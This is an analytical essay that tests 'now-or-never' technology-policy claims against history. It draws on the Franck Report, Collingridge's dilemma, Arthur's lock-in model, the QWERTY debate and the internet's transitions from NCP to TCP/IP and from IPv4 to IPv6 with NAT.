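# Critical windows in technology policy: lock-in claims tested against history

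## What a now-or-never claim says and how to test it

People who want governments to control a new technology often argue that governments must decide now because later will be too late. This is a critical window claim, a claim that people can secure a stated outcome only if they act before a certain time or event. Scientists, campaigners and officials have made such claims about nuclear weapons, industrial chemicals, genetic engineering and the internet. Most of these claims reflect a fear of lock-in, a state in which changing an earlier choice is so expensive, or needs so much agreement, that it does not happen even when many people want it.

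An early example is *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret memorandum on how the atomic bomb would affect world politics. Seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the American bomb project, signed it on 11 June 1945. They wanted an international agreement to prevent a nuclear arms race. Without one, they wrote, the race would start in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. Other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. The scientists also thought that if the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, few governments would trust a later American offer to give the weapon up. They therefore proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

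The government decided otherwise. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a panel of scientific advisers concluded that no technical test would persuade Japan to surrender, and on 21 June the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use, backed using it as soon as possible and without warning. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. In 2005, the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Time Capsule* described the memorandum as a prescient warning of proliferation. The memorandum was right about the arms race, but it is harder to say whether it was also right about the window.

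### The parts of the claim

A critical window claim has four parts: an outcome, a deadline, a cause that closes the window, and what people lose if they miss it. In the 1945 case, the outcome is an agreement barring the race. The deadline is an event, the first demonstration, not a calendar date. The loss is the chance to prevent nuclear war by treaty.

The memorandum gives two causes. Any demonstration, even a harmless one on an island, would show other governments that the bomb works. A surprise attack would also destroy trust. The committee's proposal addressed only the second cause. The committee seems to have seen this, since it offered readers who thought an agreement hopeless a separate argument for waiting that does not depend on any window. It said those readers should want to delay any demonstration, because the United States needed another five or six years to build a substantial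 stockpile and would gain from every year in which its rivals were unsure.

The word "only" also turns one claim into two: that acting before the deadline has a fair chance of securing the outcome, and that acting afterwards has little or none. Disputes tend to concentrate on the second, but if the first is false, there is no window to close. The first was doubtful in 1945. Franck and colleagues themselves noted that Russian scientists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years, even if the Americans tried to conceal it. One would expect the arms race that followed whether the United States had missed its chance or never had one.

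### Three things called a window

The word "window" covers at least three situations, and they differ most in whether a second chance comes along.

One kind of window is the political opening, which the political scientist John Kingdon described in a 1984 book on how issues reach a government's agenda. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises his account as three separate streams: problems that compete for attention, policy ideas that people inside and outside government develop, and the politics of the moment. A policy window is an opportunity, often brief, to join the three. Joining them usually takes a "policy entrepreneur", someone willing to spend time and resources connecting a favoured solution to a current problem.

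Most of these opportunities go to waste. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone has had time to work out a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist beforehand. Even an idea that reaches the agenda may go no further, which is why Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats formal adoption as a separate step. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists several reasons a window closes, among them that a crisis passes, a key official leaves, or the problem merely seems fixed. None of these puts the policy permanently out of reach. Kingdon, quoted in Hudson's *Policy Windows*, compared a policy window to the launch window of a space flight. A crew that misses it waits for the next alignment. An advocate whose "now or never" claim rests on a scandal or an election can usually justify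 only "now, or after a wait of unknown length".

Historians of institutions call a short period of unusual freedom that sets the course for a long one a critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a relatively short time in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Afterwards the options shrink and later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events, which is known as path dependence. "Short" here means short relative to what follows. A decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for one that arrives the next year. A juncture also belongs to a particular institution, so a period that remakes a country's party system may leave its courts unchanged. One of the paper's examples is the rule for which side of the road to use. After some years of uncertainty, Paris introduced an official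 keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the French standard across much of Europe.

A period still counts as a critical juncture if people had a real chance to change an institution, considered it and kept the old arrangement. Capoccia and Kelemen call such cases near misses. Leaving them out biases the evidence, because a researcher who traces today's institutions backwards will find only the moments when something changed.

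Capoccia and Kelemen also offer a rough measure of how critical a juncture was:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 0.33 on the first factor. One that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05, even if it comes hours before the event and looks far more dramatic. Nobody knows these probabilities for real historical events, and the two political scientists advise against calculating scores. The formula is still useful for checking window claims because it is based on how much the moment changed the odds, which is easy to confuse with how tense the moment felt.

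The remaining kind of window is a physical or technical point of no return. A gas may stay in the air for decades after factories stop making it, and an organism that breeds in the wild may be impossible to recall. An election cannot reopen this kind of window. Such points often come at the end of a slow build-up, and Capoccia and Kelemen insist that a tipping point of this sort is not a critical juncture. A cumulative cause steadily raises the probability of the outcome until it crosses a threshold, so there is no brief period in which choices matter unusually much. Action just before the threshold might have prevented the change, but so might action ten years earlier. A deadline can therefore be real without the present being an unusually important time to act.

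Actual claims mix these kinds. The 1945 memorandum, for example, concerns both technical knowledge and political trust. Once the world knew that the bomb worked, no government could take that knowledge back, but governments do sometimes rebuild trust.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known general argument about timing comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must both know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought these two conditions rarely hold together. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

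*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, changing the design and use of cars would have been fairly easy, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or city smog. Today the effects are obvious but very hard to change. Collingridge called this later condition entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing many of them too. Genus and Stirling list further obstacles that Collingridge described and later writers tend to skip. Competitors concentrate on improving the same design and stop exploring others, and experts defend their existing commitments. Large projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure make mistakes slow and expensive to correct.

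Advocates of early action often cite the dilemma, but it supports only half of their case. Under the dilemma, waiting makes control harder, but people who act early do not yet know what to control. Anyone who makes a critical window claim therefore has to show that enough is already known before the difficulty of later control can support acting now. The Technology Liberation Front, a policy blog opposed to most technology regulation, treats the dilemma as an implicit call for preemptive control, which leaves out the problem of early ignorance.

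A more damaging objection is that Collingridge described a tendency without saying how strong it is. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that he was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Croy argues that for most technologies, our knowledge falls somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of a petrol car. How far such forecasts can reach is an empirical question.

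*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of managing environmental and safety risks, finds the tension between knowledge and control nearly everywhere, but much weaker in some fields than in others. Where a new product does harm through a familiar mechanism, such as exhaust from burning fuel, regulators typically fail at first and then catch up. They had a harder time when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm in something already in wide use, as happened with smog and damage to the ozone layer. The article counts late control as a success only if the environment can withstand the harm in the meantime without collapsing. Entrenchment therefore has to be measured case by case. Even Collingridge's phrase "costly and slow" describes control as difficult, and he added only that it was "not rarely impossible".

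### The test

Five cases supply the evidence on critical windows: internet standards, the refrigerant and spray-can chemicals known as CFCs, recombinant DNA research (which joins genetic material from different sources), nuclear test bans, and genetically modified crops. The questions are the same for each:

- Who made the claim, and what exactly did they say would be lost?
- What did the people in charge decide?
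- What did anyone later revise, after how long and at what cost?
- What would probably have happened had the early choice gone the other way?

The original wording of a claim is worth finding, because retellings make it sound more certain. In Atomic Archive's summary, an arms race follows inevitably from an unannounced attack on Japan. The committee wrote only that such an attack "may easily destroy" the chances of an agreement.

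Answering the last question requires a counterfactual, which is easy to abuse. Capoccia and Kelemen relay some rules from the literature on method. The alternative must have been available at the time, and preferably the decision-makers considered it and only narrowly rejected it. The gap between the altered choice and its supposed effect must be short enough that other things could plausibly have stayed the same. A demonstration on a barren island meets the first requirement, since the government's advisers considered it within days, although nothing suggests that the vote was close. One can reason about its immediate effect on opinion abroad, but a lasting agreement with the Soviet Union would have depended on many later decisions, so a guess about that is worth little.

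If one country adopted a rule that another refused, the first country's record can sometimes help show what would have happened in the second had it adopted the rule. This comparison is weaker if the later country watched the earlier one and adjusted its behaviour.

Each claim then receives one of three verdicts. *Closed* means the outcome became unobtainable, *narrowed* means people could still obtain it, but only later or with more difficulty, and *stayed open* means it remained available. The verdict applies to the outcome as the claimant stated it at the time. Otherwise an advocate could make a failed claim look right by defining the outcome more strictly afterwards, and a sceptic could make a sound claim look wrong by defining it more loosely. The verdict is *closed* for an agreement that would stop the nuclear race before it began, if that window was ever open, but plainly not for treaty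 limits of some kind on nuclear weapons.

A choice can last because people still want it, so its persistence alone doesn't show lock-in. The French still drive on the right more than two centuries after the Paris rule. Switching would be enormously expensive, but no large body of French drivers is asking to switch. Evidence of lock-in has to include people who wanted a change, tried to get it and failed because of the cost or the number of parties who had to agree.

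The other mistake is to conclude that a delay did no harm because the choice was later revised. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that respiratory illness from coal-fired power killed 23,600 people a year in the United States in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after regulators had tightened the controls. Under the three verdicts, the window for cleaner power had at most narrowed. But the verdicts only cover whether an outcome was still available, and the harm from the delay includes the deaths that occurred before the tighter controls took effect. A good outcome also doesn't show that the risk was small. Physicists switched on new particle colliders after experts had reviewed a suggestion that the collisions might destroy the Earth, and nothing happened. The same article allows that the experts may have assessed the risk correctly, or that the step may have been dangerous and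 the physicists lucky.

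## How an early lead can become permanent

Economists say a technology has increasing returns when each person who chooses it makes it more attractive to the next. A telephone is worth more to its owner when more people have one, and an engine that sells well tends to improve because its makers gain experience. A small early lead may then grow until nobody chooses anything else, so the window for choosing an alternative can close without anyone deciding to close it. People who say that an early choice of technology will be irreversible often rely on this mechanism.

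The standard model of how an early lead becomes permanent comes from the economist Brian Arthur, who set it out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the best-known version in 1989. He began with the example of an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. A chance event as small as a dog running into the road might determine which side gets ahead, and once that side is far enough ahead, other drivers use it too.

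### Arthur's model

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time as their old equipment wears out. Each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Arthur imagines an observer who knows everything about these people except the order in which they will arrive, so each new arrival looks equally likely to be of either type. "Chance" in the model means only that the observer doesn't know this order.

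In slightly simplified notation, let g be the extra value people get from the technology they prefer, and r the value that each earlier adopter adds. If a people have already chosen A and b people have chosen B, someone who prefers B compares two amounts:

value of A = r × a

value of B = g + r × b

This person gives up B and takes A when the first amount exceeds the second, which happens when

a − b > g / r

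By the same reasoning, people who prefer A switch to B once B leads by more than g / r. While the lead is smaller than that, everyone chooses the technology they prefer, and each adoption is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. Past that point, both types choose the leader, so every new adoption widens the gap. Arthur showed that the market must eventually cross one of the two thresholds.

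Without increasing returns, an early lead doesn't become permanent. If returns are constant (r is zero), nobody ever abandons their favourite and the market drifts towards an even split. If returns diminish (r is negative), people abandon their favourite when it gets too far ahead, and the split is again even. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as it spreads because the best dam sites are used first.

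Suppose now that g is 10 and r is 1, and that people who are exactly indifferent choose the leader. The market then tips when one technology leads by 10. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as the old problem of gambler's ruin, in which a player bets until reaching a target or going broke. Let p(d) be A's chance of winning when it leads by d. The next arrival raises or lowers the lead by one with equal probability, so

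p(d) = ½ p(d + 1) + ½ p(d − 1)

This makes p a straight line, running from 0 at a lead of −10 to 1 at a lead of 10:

p(d) = (d + 10) / 20

A lead of 5 therefore gives a 75% chance of winning. By similar reasoning, a market that starts from a lead of d takes another 100 − d² adoptions, on average, to tip. That is 100 adoptions from an even start and 75 from a lead of 5.

After 100 adoptions, a technology with a lead of 10 has 55 users and its rival has 45. In the model, that lead has already decided the contest, though anyone looking at the market shares would think it was still open. The contest lasts 100 adoptions on average, but the standard deviation is about 81, and it would end after only ten if the first ten adopters all chose the same technology. The model therefore does contain a critical window, but people inside it would struggle to say when it will close.

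Reopening the competition becomes steadily more expensive as the lead grows. When A leads by 11, a subsidy slightly above 1 would persuade the next person who prefers B to buy it. When A leads by 50, the subsidy would have to exceed 40. Arthur concluded that under increasing returns "timing becomes all-important" and that a government with a clear favourite should help it at the start. He added that, as in Collingridge's dilemma, governments may not know which technology deserves the help, and that exploring many of them is expensive too.

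Nothing in this example makes the winner the worse technology. The two are mirror images, so neither result is better overall. To show that a market can settle on the wrong one, Arthur used technologies that improve at different rates. In *Path Dependence* (1998), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, his best-known critics, reproduce the payoffs from his 1989 article. Some of them are:

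| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 34 |

In this example, everyone has the same tastes. The first person chooses A because it pays 10 and B pays 4, and each adoption makes A more attractive to the next person. After 100 adoptions A pays 20, but B would have paid 34 if everyone had chosen it. Chance plays no part in this outcome. The claim that an accident decided the outcome is therefore separate from the claim that the wrong technology won, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Advocates of early action usually need to show that the wrong technology won.

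### Relaxing the assumptions

Arthur deliberately kept the model simple, and the result depends on what he left out. For example, nobody in the model ever switches. If people could switch one at a time, the market would probably tip faster, because B's existing users could leave as soon as A was far enough ahead. To undo the result, many people have to switch together, and someone has to organise them. The internet's slow move away from its old address system, IPv4, is an example.

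The model also has no converters, such as adapters or translation software. Suppose a converter gives users of each technology a fraction c of the benefit they would get if the other technology's users had chosen theirs. The lead then matters less, and the threshold rises from g / r to

g / (r × (1 − c))

With c at one half, the market in the worked example tips at a lead of 20 instead of 10, after an average of 400 adoptions instead of 100. With a perfect converter, it never tips. This seems to me the most useful result for policy, because a government that cannot tell which technology is better can still keep the choice open by making the two compatible. Arthur noted that both technologies may also survive if the benefits of popularity level off.

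People in the model also have no foresight. Liebowitz and Margolis object that anyone who could see the whole payoff table, and expected a hundred others to follow, would choose B from the start. They point out that people bought FM radios and CD players on this sort of forecast. Arthur thought foresight could just as easily make matters worse, because people who expect A to win have a reason to choose it. Both outcomes are possible, because knowing that B would be better for everyone helps only people who also expect others to choose it.

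The last omission is a sponsor, meaning someone who owns a technology and will pay people to adopt it. If a company owned B, it could compensate early buyers for the difference in payoff. Assuming the payoffs rise evenly between the columns of the table, the first buyer needs 6, the next 5.7, and so on down to nothing at the twenty-first. The total cost is about 63, and after that buyers choose B without being paid. The owner could easily recover the money from later buyers, who gain far more from B than from A. A's owner might also pay buyers, but has less to gain. The argument is strong where someone owns the better option, knows it is better and can raise the money, but open standards and safety rules have no such owner.

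### The QWERTY dispute

The first evidence that real markets get stuck came from the typewriter. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the standard keyboard, introduced in the 1870s, survived because of when people adopted it, not because it was good. AcaWiki's *Clio and the economics of QWERTY* lists the three parts of his explanation: technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and quasi-irreversibility. Keyboards and typists' training had to match, the common layout was cheaper to supply, and typists could not easily unlearn their skill. When August Dvorak, a professor of education, offered a rival layout in the 1930s, most typists had already trained on QWERTY, so employers bought QWERTY machines, as the BBC's *How did the qwerty keyboard become so popular?* explains. David repeated a claim that typists who retrained on Dvorak's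 layout would recover the cost within ten days of finishing.

Liebowitz and Margolis attacked that claim in a 1990 article, "The Fable of the Keys". They traced most of the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard to Dvorak's own writings. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak had also supervised a US Navy study often cited in its favour, which they judged rigged. Other studies found little or no advantage. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) went further and found that QWERTY and its foreign versions were highly efficient solutions to the problems their designers faced.

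Other well-known examples of lock-in have also weakened. Sony's Beta video format had a two-year head start over VHS and still lost. Liebowitz and Margolis attribute this to recording time, since an early Beta cassette held one hour, too little for a film. Arthur's 1983 paper quotes Thorstein Veblen's mockery of the "silly little bobtail carriages" on British goods railways. But Van Vleck later concluded, in a study that Liebowitz and Margolis found convincing, that Britain's small coal wagons suited British conditions.

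To sort out what such cases prove, Liebowitz and Margolis proposed three degrees of path dependence in 1995:

- *First degree*: an early choice persists, but it does no harm.
- *Second degree*: the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time, and changing it is now expensive.
- *Third degree*: the choice is worse, and people could have known and chosen better by some feasible means.

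They accept that the first two are common. They argue that only the third counts as a market failure, and they found no proven case of it in private markets.

A critical window claim is in effect a forecast of third-degree path dependence, meaning that a better choice exists, people can recognise it now, and they will regret missing it. The early ignorance Collingridge described belongs to the second degree, where a choice can end in lock-in even though nobody made an avoidable mistake. Regulators still have to live with such a choice, so the second degree matters for governance even if economists don't call it a failure.

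In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), David defended his position against critics who asked why no large employer of typists had found it profitable to change keyboards. He thought this test was circular because it relies on the assumption that markets correct their own failures. The most profitable choice for one firm, given everyone else's habits, may not be the best one for everyone. He also asked why the burden of proof should fall only on those who doubt that markets reach good results. Lewin, who reviewed the debate, thought the two sides often talked past each other.

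David is right that a failure to switch doesn't prove that the existing choice is good. But QWERTY is poor evidence of harm unless the alternative was better, and his critics weakened that claim more than any other. His account of how a standard persists is still believable, but it isn't enough to justify costly action now to prevent a bad lock-in.

### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which option is better, so that question is not in dispute. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan used this advantage in "The Quest for QWERTY" (2009). According to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, they put eighty participants into groups of four and had them choose between two platforms over fifteen periods. For the first third of the periods, only one platform was available, usually the inferior one. After that, participants could choose either.

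The groups played sixty such contests and never got stuck on the inferior platform, Hossain and Morgan report in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). When the better platform arrived second and cost more to join, it grew more slowly but still reached 90% of the market after four periods. They concluded that lock-in was more a theoretical concern than a danger in real markets.

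Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian students and got different results after a small change. Each group had two pairs of players, comparable to two buyers and two sellers. With the original payoffs, the groups again settled on the better platform. They then raised one payoff, the reward for being, for example, the only seller on the inferior platform when both buyers were there. In the version that raised it from 13 to 24, the better platform's share stayed below 30% over the last ten periods. Standard theory predicts that this change would have no effect, because no stable outcome includes a player in that position.

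They also found that when the inferior platform came first, players were about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one under the changed payoffs. The estimate for the original payoffs was 9 points, though it was less certain. But the early lead did not produce lock-in under the changed payoffs, because the groups failed to agree on any platform. In the final round, 27% of players switched platforms from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs.

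Another experiment, *Do traders learn to select efficient market institutions?*, let buyers and sellers choose between two kinds of market. In one condition both markets stayed in use, partly because sellers could earn more per sale in the less efficient one. Traders may not all settle on the more efficient market if its gains are uneven.

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions Arthur described. Hossain and Morgan's players could move every period, had no investment to abandon and only had to coordinate with three others. Their result is good evidence that a small group which can see the better option will usually settle on it, but much weaker evidence of what millions of people with sunk costs will do when they disagree about which option is better. Even Marginal Revolution, which suggests laying the theory to rest, makes an exception for languages, where switching is difficult.

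### From markets to politics

In 2000 the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that increasing returns are stronger in politics than in markets, because laws and treaties have no price and nobody can buy a better constitution from a competitor. Political action usually works only if enough other people join in, so people tend to back what others already back. Laws bind even those who dislike them, and people make plans that depend on those laws. Those who win power can use it to change the rules in their own favour. Pierson also thought that mistakes last longer in politics, because their causes are harder to trace, politicians look to the next election, and people often design institutions to be hard to change.

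Liebowitz and Margolis, who reject most claims of lock-in in markets, concede much of this. In their account, bad outcomes are fixed mainly by people who can profit from fixing them. Under a despot this may fail, because the people who would gain from a change cannot write an enforceable contract to pay off the ruler. They write that inferior arrangements "might have considerable permanence" in such conditions. They are also less confident that law built on earlier law avoids lock-in.

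Still, they doubt that politics lacks entrepreneurs altogether. A politician can win votes with a better rule, and a lawyer can win a case with a new legal theory. They cite work by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on American state laws for limited liability companies. These laws tended to become uniform, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one, as it should have been if early leads were decisive.

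Governments, unlike markets, can also order everyone to switch at once. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in 1967, which no driver on Arthur's island could have arranged. Political scientists such as Kathleen Thelen add that institutions often change while appearing to stay the same, as people attach new rules to old ones or put old rules to new uses. Researchers can count how often legislatures revise their laws.

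Pierson's argument also combines two mechanisms that need different remedies. Under increasing returns, a rule lasts because more and more people have reasons to keep it. A treaty that can be amended only by unanimous consent can last even as its support shrinks, because one government can block a change. Converters and early subsidies counteract the first mechanism, but the second depends on the revision rule, which negotiators choose when they write the treaty.

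## Internet standards and the cost of moving everyone at once

A protocol is a set of rules that computers follow to exchange data. Engineers replaced the basic protocol of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in a little over a year. They chose a successor to the new protocol in the mid-1990s, but about half of the world's internet users still don't use it. Each user gains when more people adopt the same protocol, so increasing returns favoured the old one both times. The outcomes differed because of how many people had to switch, whether anyone could force them to, and how easily they could keep using the old protocol.

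### A network with an off switch

ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began installing the ARPANET in 1969. The network's computers used a protocol called NCP, which could not support the radio and satellite networks the agency also wanted to connect, so researchers developed TCP/IP to replace it. In *NCP/TCP transition plan*, Postel (1981) said it was urgent for every site to begin work on TCP/IP by 1 January 1982, and set 1 January 1983 as the date on which the network would drop NCP.

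During the year in between, the plan relied on a few relay machines that ran both protocols and passed mail, files and remote logins between NCP-only and TCP-only machines. Postel guessed that the load on the relays would grow with the product of the sizes of these two groups, which would make it greatest halfway through the change. In his forecast, which he called speculative, this product rises from 356 in January 1982 to 3,825 in September, then falls to zero as the last machines convert. If the first 200 machines had split evenly, with none running both protocols, it would have been 10,000.

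The agency could also enforce its deadline, because the ARPANET's switching computers could recognise and reject NCP traffic. According to Vinton Cerf, who had managed the agency's internet programme, the operators turned NCP off for a day in mid-1982 to show that they were serious, and for two days that autumn. They turned it off permanently on 1 January 1983 (Cerf and Aboba 1993).

In practice, not every site switched on the day. Malis (2023), in *Memories of Flag Day?*, describes running the switch with code he had written himself. Some sites had permission to keep using NCP, and the list of exceptions grew in the first days of 1983 as phone calls came in. The list soon shrank, and by the end of the year very few NCP-only machines remained. Other sites met the deadline with software that barely worked. Partridge (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, recalls hearing that several of them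 could not get mail running and sent all of it to a more competent site to forward.

Another participant, writing in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, objects to calling this a "flag day", engineers' term for a change everyone makes at once. Sites had a long time to prepare and could run both protocols until the deadline. Malis still thinks NCP would have lasted much longer without enforcement. The two accounts are compatible, since the converters made the transition manageable and shutting off NCP forced sites to complete it.

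Postel's deadline was administrative. Nothing suggests that TCP/IP would have become unobtainable if the agency had waited until 1984, so the verdict on replacing NCP is *stayed open*. Switching every computer at once, however, became impractical as the network grew. Cerf counted a couple of hundred computers on the network at the time of the switch and more than 1.3 million, on more than 10,000 networks, in January 1993. By then, no one could turn off the old protocol for all of them. By Postel's measure, an even split between protocols in 1993 would have loaded the relays about 42 million times as heavily as an even split of the original 200 machines.

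### A government mandate fails

The Defense Department tried to repeat the exercise a few years later. International standards bodies had been developing a rival family of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which most governments expected to replace TCP/IP. In a 1987 policy statement, the department planned to make OSI its only mandatory set of protocols two years after a federal OSI standard took effect. That standard, the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), appeared in 1988. From August 1990 it required federal agencies to ask for OSI when they bought new networking equipment. In 1995 the government revised the rule so that agencies could buy TCP/IP instead.

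GOSIP regulated what agencies bought, so an agency could buy OSI software and leave it unused. TCP/IP already worked. Cerf and Aboba recount that the research agency had paid for a Unix version, which went into the widely used Berkeley release, and that companies such as Sun built products on it. OSI's lower layers, which move data between machines, had no comparable network in operation. An agency that switched would have cut itself off from most of the people it wanted to reach.

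Converters helped the incumbent. The engineer Marshall Rose proposed running OSI's mail and directory services on top of TCP, so people could try them before an OSI network existed. This gave OSI's applications some users but removed a reason to build an OSI network. Cerf described the same thing happening to other systems. Once a network connects enough people, the makers of rival systems find it more useful to send their traffic through it than to build their own networks.

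OSI had a last chance in 1992, when the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design, recommended OSI's network protocol, CLNP, as the basis for the next version of IP. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body of engineers that writes internet standards, rejected the idea after what Bradner and Mankin (1995), in *The Recommendation for the IP Next Generation Protocol*, call "spirited discussion", and asked for other proposals.

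The governments assumed that they could let TCP/IP spread for the time being and still replace it later with an official standard, which is the opposite of a now-or-never claim. The verdict for OSI as the general network is *closed*, although parts of it survive, including the certificate format that websites use to prove their identity. The case is only moderate evidence of lock-in because it was mostly officials and standards bodies who wanted the change. Most of those who would have had to move seem to have preferred what they had.

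### Why IPv4 has 32-bit addresses

A stronger example is the version of IP that the ARPANET adopted in 1983, now called IPv4. Every machine on a network needs an address. An IPv4 address has 32 binary digits, or bits, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses.

Engineers had argued for about a year over whether IP addresses should be 32 bits, 128 bits or variable in length. Cerf (2019), in *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?*, remembers that 128 bits seemed "way over the top" and that programmers worried about the extra computing needed to read variable-length addresses. As programme manager, he chose 32 bits in 1977 because that left ample room for a trial and he did not want another round of implementation and testing. In *IPv4 address size debate*, Cerf (2009) explains that he thought of it as an experiment which, if successful, would lead to a properly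 designed production version, a step he says "we sort of neglected".

By 1990 the shortage of IPv4 addresses was obvious. *IPv4 address length technical design* (van Aart, 2012) reproduces a message in which Cerf says that changing the address length would have meant modifying every one of a fairly large number of operating systems, and stopgaps seemed more convenient.

This is one of the better counterfactuals in the history of technology because a longer address was available, the decision-makers considered it, and it had serious supporters. It would have used more memory and processing time on every packet of data, which mattered on the computers of the 1970s, but it would probably have prevented the later shortage. The length was easy to change from 1977 to the early 1980s, and there was no public warning that this period was ending. The case fits Collingridge's dilemma well, except that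 some of the engineers had already foreseen the problem.

### The forecasts and the first stopgap

In August 1990, three engineers told an IETF meeting that class B addresses would run out by March 1994 at the current rate. The registries then handed out addresses in three main block sizes. A class A block held about 16.8 million addresses, a class B block 65,536 and a class C block 256. An organisation with 2,000 computers was too big for a class C block, so it took a class B block and used about 3% of it.

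Giving that organisation eight class C blocks would have saved addresses but lengthened the tables that the internet's main routers use to direct traffic. The tables were already growing about one and a half times as fast as memory technology was improving. Bradner and Mankin describe a choice between limiting the internet's growth and disrupting the network with new technology.

The IETF's first remedy was CIDR (Classless Inter-Domain Routing), which it adopted in 1993. CIDR allows address blocks whose size is any power of two, so the organisation with 2,000 computers can have a block of 2,048 addresses and use 98% of it. A provider can also combine its customers' blocks into a single entry in the routing tables. Only the people who ran routers and handed out addresses had to do anything. The class B forecast no longer applied, because it had assumed that nothing would change.

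The next forecast, made by an IETF working group in 1994, was more accurate. It projected that the whole IPv4 address space would run out between 2005 and 2011. Some engineers thought this too optimistic and others too pessimistic. The ISP Column (2008), by the address researcher Geoff Huston, predicted that the central pool would run out in February 2011. IPJ (2011), a journal for network engineers, reported that the central registry handed out its last blocks that month.

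In January 1995 Bradner and Mankin recommended IPv6, which has 128-bit addresses, as the successor to IPv4. They thought there was time to add other features, such as encryption and automatic configuration. They expected both protocols to operate for a long period, and listed at least 27 of the 51 full internet standards as needing revision. IPv6 could not communicate directly with IPv4. APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, reports in *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) that engineers explored designs that would have absorbed IPv4 unchanged, but that these did not prove viable.

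### How address translation removed the pressure

The stopgap that lasted was network address translation, or NAT. Egevang and Francis (1994), in *The IP Network Address Translator (NAT)*, described it as follows:

1. A company gives its computers private addresses, which other companies also use internally.
2. When one of these computers contacts the outside world, a box at the edge of the company's network replaces the private address with a public one and records the pair in a table.
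3. The reply comes back to the public address. The box looks it up in the table and forwards the reply to the right computer.

The 1994 design saved addresses because few computers contacted the outside world at any one time, so a small pool of public addresses could serve many of them. Later boxes also rewrote port numbers, the 16-bit labels that separate one connection from another, so that many computers could share a single public address at once. APNIC Labs (2022), the registry's research arm, estimates in a set of slides that NAT added about 20 bits of usable capacity to IPv4. Each bit doubles the capacity, so 20 bits multiply it by about a million.

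A company could install NAT without changing its own computers or anyone else's. Network Translation, Inc.'s *PIX White Paper 1994* (1994) was already advertising a finished product. But Egevang and Francis thought NAT unsuitable as a long-term solution, and perhaps even as a short-term one, because it broke some programs, interfered with some kinds of encryption and hid the identity of individual machines. Six years later, a document by the IETF's Network Working Group noted that NAT was becoming widespread despite their warning.

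Without NAT, the shortage of IPv4 addresses would have made IPv6 steadily more attractive. New networks would have had to start with IPv6 alone. Existing users could not have reached them directly, so each new network would have given those users another reason to add IPv6. In Arthur's model, IPv4 was heading for diminishing returns.

NAT removed that pressure on both newcomers and existing users. A newcomer could put many customers behind one IPv4 address and reach everyone, and existing users could stay on IPv4 without losing contact with anyone. A network that adopted IPv6 still had to pay to run IPv4 as well, to reach networks that hadn't switched, and could drop it only after nearly everyone else had moved.

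The price of IPv4 addresses still gives providers only a weak incentive to adopt IPv6. CircleID's *The Internet's Address Crisis* gives an average price of $22 per address in late 2025, after a steep rise between 2015 and 2021 and a later fall. At that price, a provider that puts 50 customers behind each address would pay 44 cents per customer. According to slides from APNIC Labs (2025), neither users nor the companies that distribute content care much which protocol they use, and they won't pay a network operator extra for IPv6.

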